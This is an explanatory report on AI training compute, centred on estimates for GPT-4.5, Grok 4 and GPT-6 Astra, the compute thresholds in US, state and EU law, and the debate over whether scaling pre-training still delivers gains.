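The usual estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach that total in 246 million H100-hours, each chip must have averaged 5.6 × 10^14 operations per second. This is 57 per cent of the H100's peak at 16-bit precision, which would be unusually high, or 29 per cent of its peak at 8-bit precision, which would be ordinary. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, the same hours give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Part of the apparent gap between Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 therefore comes from assumptions about chip speed.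 In H100-hours, the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is three quarters of the estimate for Grok 4.

Some people suggested that xAI had reached 10^27 FLOP. Transformer called that claim dubious, since other estimates were closer to 10^26. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs and he did not expect a new run of that size until 2027.

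By late 2026 developers had come close to 10^27 FLOP. The New York Times reported on 15 October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations to train, up from 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh 2026). Parekh describes the increase as fifty-million-fold, which implies about 9 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. That would be nearly twice the training compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in September 2026 as the largest known training run. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a higher figure, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, for a run that was "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model. The post's figure is a guess, so GPT-6 Astra is the stronger candidate for the largest known run, though neither company has confirmed a total.

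In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its projections for 2027 ranged from 10 models in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. Published estimates identify far fewer models than the median projection. They put Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra above the threshold, while GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Mythos 5 are likely or possibly above it. The true number may well be higher, because leading developers now rarely publish the information needed to estimate training compute. Epoch also counts a base model and all its later post-trained versions as one model, so new product names may not increase the total.

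There is some reason to think the shortfall is partly real. Epoch's median projection assumed that the largest training run's compute would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a largest run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 would have been followed by one of about 5 × 10^27 by September 2026. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is less than a fifth of that. OpenAI's GPT-5 also used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

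### Where the threshold survives in law

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that restricted sending the weights of some AI models abroad. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule identified those models by a compute threshold, as the 2023 order had done. Developers would have needed permission to export the weights, a stricter requirement than reporting. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*.

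Trump's order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release and explicitly rules out licensing, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. The order also emphasises cybersecurity and directs agencies to assess how advanced models could serve in cyber attack and defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

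California adopted the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Like Biden's order, the law requires disclosure but does not require developers to get a license for their models.

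California's SB 53 explicitly counts post-training compute. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. This makes the threshold harder to avoid now that developers put more of their compute into later stages.

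New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also set a minimum training cost of $100 million. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

As training methods improve, models trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Over the three years after Biden's order, that compounds to a factor of 6 to 150. A model trained with 10^26 operations in late 2026 should therefore be much more capable than the models Biden's officials had in mind when they chose the threshold, and a model as capable as those could now fall well below it.

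The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act's preamble counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total, while Biden's order was vague about these stages. In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and put two above 10^26. GPT-4.5 would be above the European threshold even if Epoch's estimate from test scores were five times too high.

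## What the extra compute bought, and how the model was received

### Test scores and price

At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its everyday chat model, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test but trailed o3-mini badly in mathematics and on one of two coding tests.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
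| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | 37.1% | 61.8% | 80.3% |

AIME is an American competition for school students. Its two 2024 papers have 30 questions in total, so the scores amount to about 11 correct answers for GPT-4.5, 3 for GPT-4o and 26 for o3-mini. The coding results are mixed. GPT-4.5 was 23 percentage points behind o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, but on SWE-Lancer, which values each job at the price a client paid for it, GPT-4.5 completed $186,125 of work and o3-mini $89,625.

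The gain in knowledge is clearest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard. OpenAI reported the share of wrong answers as the "hallucination rate", and GPT-4.5's was far below GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 declined to answer only about one question in 250 (its right and wrong answers add up to 99.6 per cent), so it made fewer false statements by storing more facts rather than by declining to answer. One would expect this of a larger pre-trained model, which has more parameters in which to store facts. Step-by-step reasoning can help a small model solve a mathematics problem, but it can't supply a date the model never stored.

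OpenAI also asked human testers to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The testers preferred GPT-4.5 on 57 to 63 per cent of queries, depending on the type.

GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 times GPT-4o's input price of $2.50 and 15 times its output price of $10. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, pointed out that the original GPT-4 was also expensive, at $30 and $60 for its standard version. OpenAI then cut its prices to $10 and $30 with GPT-4 Turbo and again with GPT-4o. Lambert expected similar cuts for GPT-4.5, but OpenAI withdrew the model.

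### The reviews

Axios reported that Altman wrote that GPT-4.5 was the first model that felt "like talking to a thoughtful person". Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, had tested the model and told Axios it was about 20 per cent better at extracting the right information from very large datasets. He thought banks and law firms would pay five or ten times more for a model like this, though OpenAI was charging 15 to 30 times more.

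Most reviewers saw a modest improvement. Cade Metz of the New York Times thought the model was unlikely to cause as much excitement as GPT-4 had. Eric Schwartz of TechRadar liked how it handled subtext but wrote that "it doesn't feel like an enormous leap" from GPT-4o. Lambert ranked it in the middle on most code and technical tests, behind models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and judged it "not worth paying more for".

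Some evidence went against even the claim that GPT-4.5 wrote better. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran polls comparing samples from GPT-4.5 and the latest GPT-4o, and most voters preferred GPT-4o. Online polls are weak evidence, and these results conflict with those from OpenAI's own testers. Lambert suspected that OpenAI had trained the latest GPT-4o on outputs from GPT-4.5, a technique called distillation. If so, the polls compared GPT-4.5 with a smaller model that already had some of its strengths, and GPT-4o users were also benefiting from the extra compute.

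### The Turing test

GPT-4.5's best result outside OpenAI's own tests was in a Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then say which was the person. They recruited 126 students and 158 workers from Prolific, an online research panel, and analysed 1,023 games.

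When GPT-4.5 was told to play a young, introverted person who uses slang and knows internet culture, judges picked it over the real person as the human in 73 per cent of games (69 per cent among students and 76 per cent on Prolific). Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with the same persona, was picked in 56 per cent of games.

Much of GPT-4.5's success depended on the persona. It won 73 per cent with the persona but 36 per cent when told only to convince the judge, slightly less than Llama's 38 per cent with the same instruction. GPT-4o won 21 per cent, but Jones and Bergen tested it only without a persona, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4.5's 36 per cent. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent.

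The comparison with Llama is more informative about compute, because Epoch AI puts the largest Llama 3 model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well below most estimates for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did 17 points better than Llama when both played the persona, and no better when neither did. So GPT-4.5 may have been better at following a detailed instruction about how to behave, though differences between Meta's and OpenAI's post-training could explain this as well as size could. The judges also made small talk in 61 per cent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, so they tested conversation much more than intellect.

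### Withdrawal

OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers. On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks later, it announced that GPT-4.1 would replace the model in its API, the service through which outside software uses OpenAI's models. API access ended on 14 July. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4.5 from most ChatGPT subscriptions but kept it for Pro subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT altogether on 27 June 2026.

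GPT-4.1 was much cheaper than GPT-4.5 and about as capable. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on it, and GPT-4.1 scored 137.5. Developers had little reason to pay for the larger model unless they valued its knowledge or prose.

### The case that scaling had failed

News reports in autumn 2024 suggested that AI companies were getting too little from larger pre-training runs, and Transformer notes that GPT-4.5's reception seemed to confirm this. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", an informal name for Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. This is an outsider's belief about OpenAI's opinion, but it fits the SWE-bench result. Epoch thought training Claude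 3.5 Sonnet had taken 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, at most a fifth of the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5.

Other small models also scored close to GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 had the highest score of any non-reasoning model when it came out, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, had reached 135.8 three weeks earlier. In March 2025 an updated DeepSeek-V3 scored 137.1. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, around a sixtieth of what GPT-4.5 probably used.

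These comparisons are good evidence that OpenAI could have achieved the same performance at lower cost by 2025, but weaker evidence that additional compute had stopped helping. The smaller models also used newer methods, and DeepSeek's had help from a reasoning model. Isolating the effect of compute would require holding the methods fixed.

### GPT-4 as the baseline

Defenders of scaling reply that critics compared GPT-4.5 with the wrong model. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, Trevor Chow (tmychow) blames the disappointment mainly on the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Users had already received two years of improvements in small steps before GPT-4.5, whereas GPT-4 was a much larger visible jump over GPT-3.5.

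Epoch's index partly supports this. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher than the original GPT-4, which scored 126.2, and GPT-4 scored 13.2 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two steps were similar in size, given that the scores are uncertain by several points. But GPT-4o scored only about 129, so users who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 still got most of the improvement since GPT-4. The intermediate chat models therefore can't explain all of the disappointment.

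The size of the increase in compute matters as well. Benchmark scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, at least in the middle of their range, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. With 100 times the compute per whole-number generation, a tenfold increase should bring half of a generation's improvement. If OpenAI used only three times the operations of GPT-4, as Epoch's estimate from test scores implies, the increase was about a quarter of a generation:

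log(3) ÷ log(100) ≈ 0.24

This reply explains why nobody should have expected a GPT-5 from the run, but it also supports part of the critics' case. If each further improvement of the same size takes ten times the compute, the cost soon becomes very hard to justify, even though the trend holds.

### Reasoning models changed the standard

By February 2025, users were comparing GPT-4.5 with reasoning models. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, so comparing the two gives a fairly clean measure of the effect of reasoning training. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index and the original V3 scored 133.1, a gain of 6.6 points without a larger base model. GPT-4.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 in December 2024, two months before GPT-4.5 came out.

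Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5 scored 5 points below o1, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the faster rate.

OpenAI's launch comparison couldn't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-4.5 was larger than o3-mini but only o3-mini had reasoning training. A reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 would have been a more useful test, but OpenAI never released one. There were reasons to expect such a model to do well. Lambert noted that DeepSeek's R1 paper and related work had found reinforcement learning more effective on bigger models, and OpenAI described models like GPT-4.5 as a stronger foundation for reasoning.

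Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, concluded more narrowly from o1's advantage on most problems that pre-training "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". That seems right as a claim about where to spend the next dollar. Pre-training can deliver exactly the improvement that the trend predicts and still be a poor purchase at current prices.

### Chow's calculation

Chow tested whether GPT-4.5 matched the trend. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models over eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Chow used these models to fit a relationship between pre-training compute and benchmark performance, assuming that Meta's methods had barely changed in that time and that differences in score therefore came mostly from differences in compute.

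Chow then estimated GPT-4's pre-training compute at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, multiplied it by ten to get 2.5 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, and used the trend to find the expected scores at that level. GPT-4.5 was "on track with, if not beating" the trend. A second calculation, which added the expected gain to GPT-4's scores and allowed for methods becoming four times as efficient each year, gave very similar results.

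A rough version of the first calculation is possible with Epoch's index. Meta trained the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on about the same number of tokens, so their compute differs by a factor of about 51. They scored 115.4 and 129.0:

13.6 points ÷ log10(51) ≈ 8 points per tenfold increase in compute

If GPT-4.5 was trained with 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, it used 5.5 times the compute of the largest Llama. That would add another 6 points, for an expected score of 135. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. Using only the two largest Llama 3.1 models gives a flatter slope and an expected score of about 132, which GPT-4.5 exceeded by a wider margin.

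The assumption about methods is the weak point. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model rose from 122.6 in April 2024 to 127.4 in December without changing size. If Meta could gain nearly 5 points in eight months through better training, OpenAI's methods could easily account for GPT-4.5's few points above the trend. The extrapolation also goes well beyond the largest model in the sample.

Starting from GPT-4 gives a less favorable result on this index. At 8 points per tenfold increase, GPT-4.5's improvement of 11.4 points is equivalent to about 27 times the effective compute. If OpenAI used ten times the operations, better methods contributed only a 2.7-fold gain over two years, whereas Chow's rate of fourfold a year would have given 16-fold. An error of 4 points in the scores would change these results by a factor of about three, so they don't establish that methods improved more slowly than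 Chow's rate. Together, the calculations count against the idea that scaling stopped working at GPT-4.5, but they can't show that it worked as well as before.

### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored 150 on the capabilities index. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to the returns on post-training.

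Developers had typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Epoch gives the example of a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch judged that, once new reasoning techniques arrived in September 2024, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training. It also estimated, from limited data, that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In the example, that would reduce the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

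That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch's answer is that post-training needs many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a larger model because the model has to attempt tasks repeatedly as it learns. Designing high-quality training tasks also takes time. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something better soon. Lower running costs may have been another motive, though Epoch was unsure how much they mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a cheaper one.

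OpenAI was also short of chips. It had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. According to Transformer, a run of 10^27 FLOP would probably have tied up around half of them for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

OpenAI's overall use of compute still appeared to be growing. Epoch put the company's spending on research and development compute at a projected $9 billion in 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure. It also thought that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because of the experiments behind it.

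### The GPT-6 prediction

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It cited an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training stage that starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would then add heavily to the total. Epoch therefore expected the gains available from small additions of compute to run out within about a year, just as OpenAI's new data centres opened. It warned that the prediction could fail if good text or training tasks ran short.

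OpenAI returned to large pre-training runs in 2026. GPT-5.5, released that April, was its first model since GPT-4.5 with a new base model trained from scratch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. GPT-5.5 used significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same coding tasks. It cost more per token, but OpenAI said most work would cost less in total. Chow had predicted in 2025 that companies would return to pre-training because, once reasoning models write out enough steps, a larger model that needs fewer of them becomes cheaper to run.

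GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but gives no compute figure in that description. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. If so, GPT-4.5 used no more than 100,000, which is the top of Epoch's range.

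A Blackwell chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 2.5 times that of an H100. At equal utilisation and precision, 100,000 Blackwell chips would match the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in about 31 days. They would match the highest estimate, which assumes 100,000 H100s running for 165 days, in about 66 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take 104 days to perform 9 × 10^26 operations, the total implied by the New York Times figure. That is an ordinary length for a large training run, so the reported hardware is consistent with that total.

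Epoch's prediction was therefore almost certainly right, by a factor of about four if the middle estimates hold. But training compute did not return to its old pace of growth. If it had grown 100-fold per generation, GPT-6 would have used 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, while 9 × 10^26 FLOP is only about 43 times GPT-4's compute.

GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on Epoch's index, 31 points above GPT-4.5, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November with 174. OpenAI expanded both pre-training and reinforcement learning for Astra, so its score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger-scale pre-training, which GPT-4.5's critics had dismissed.
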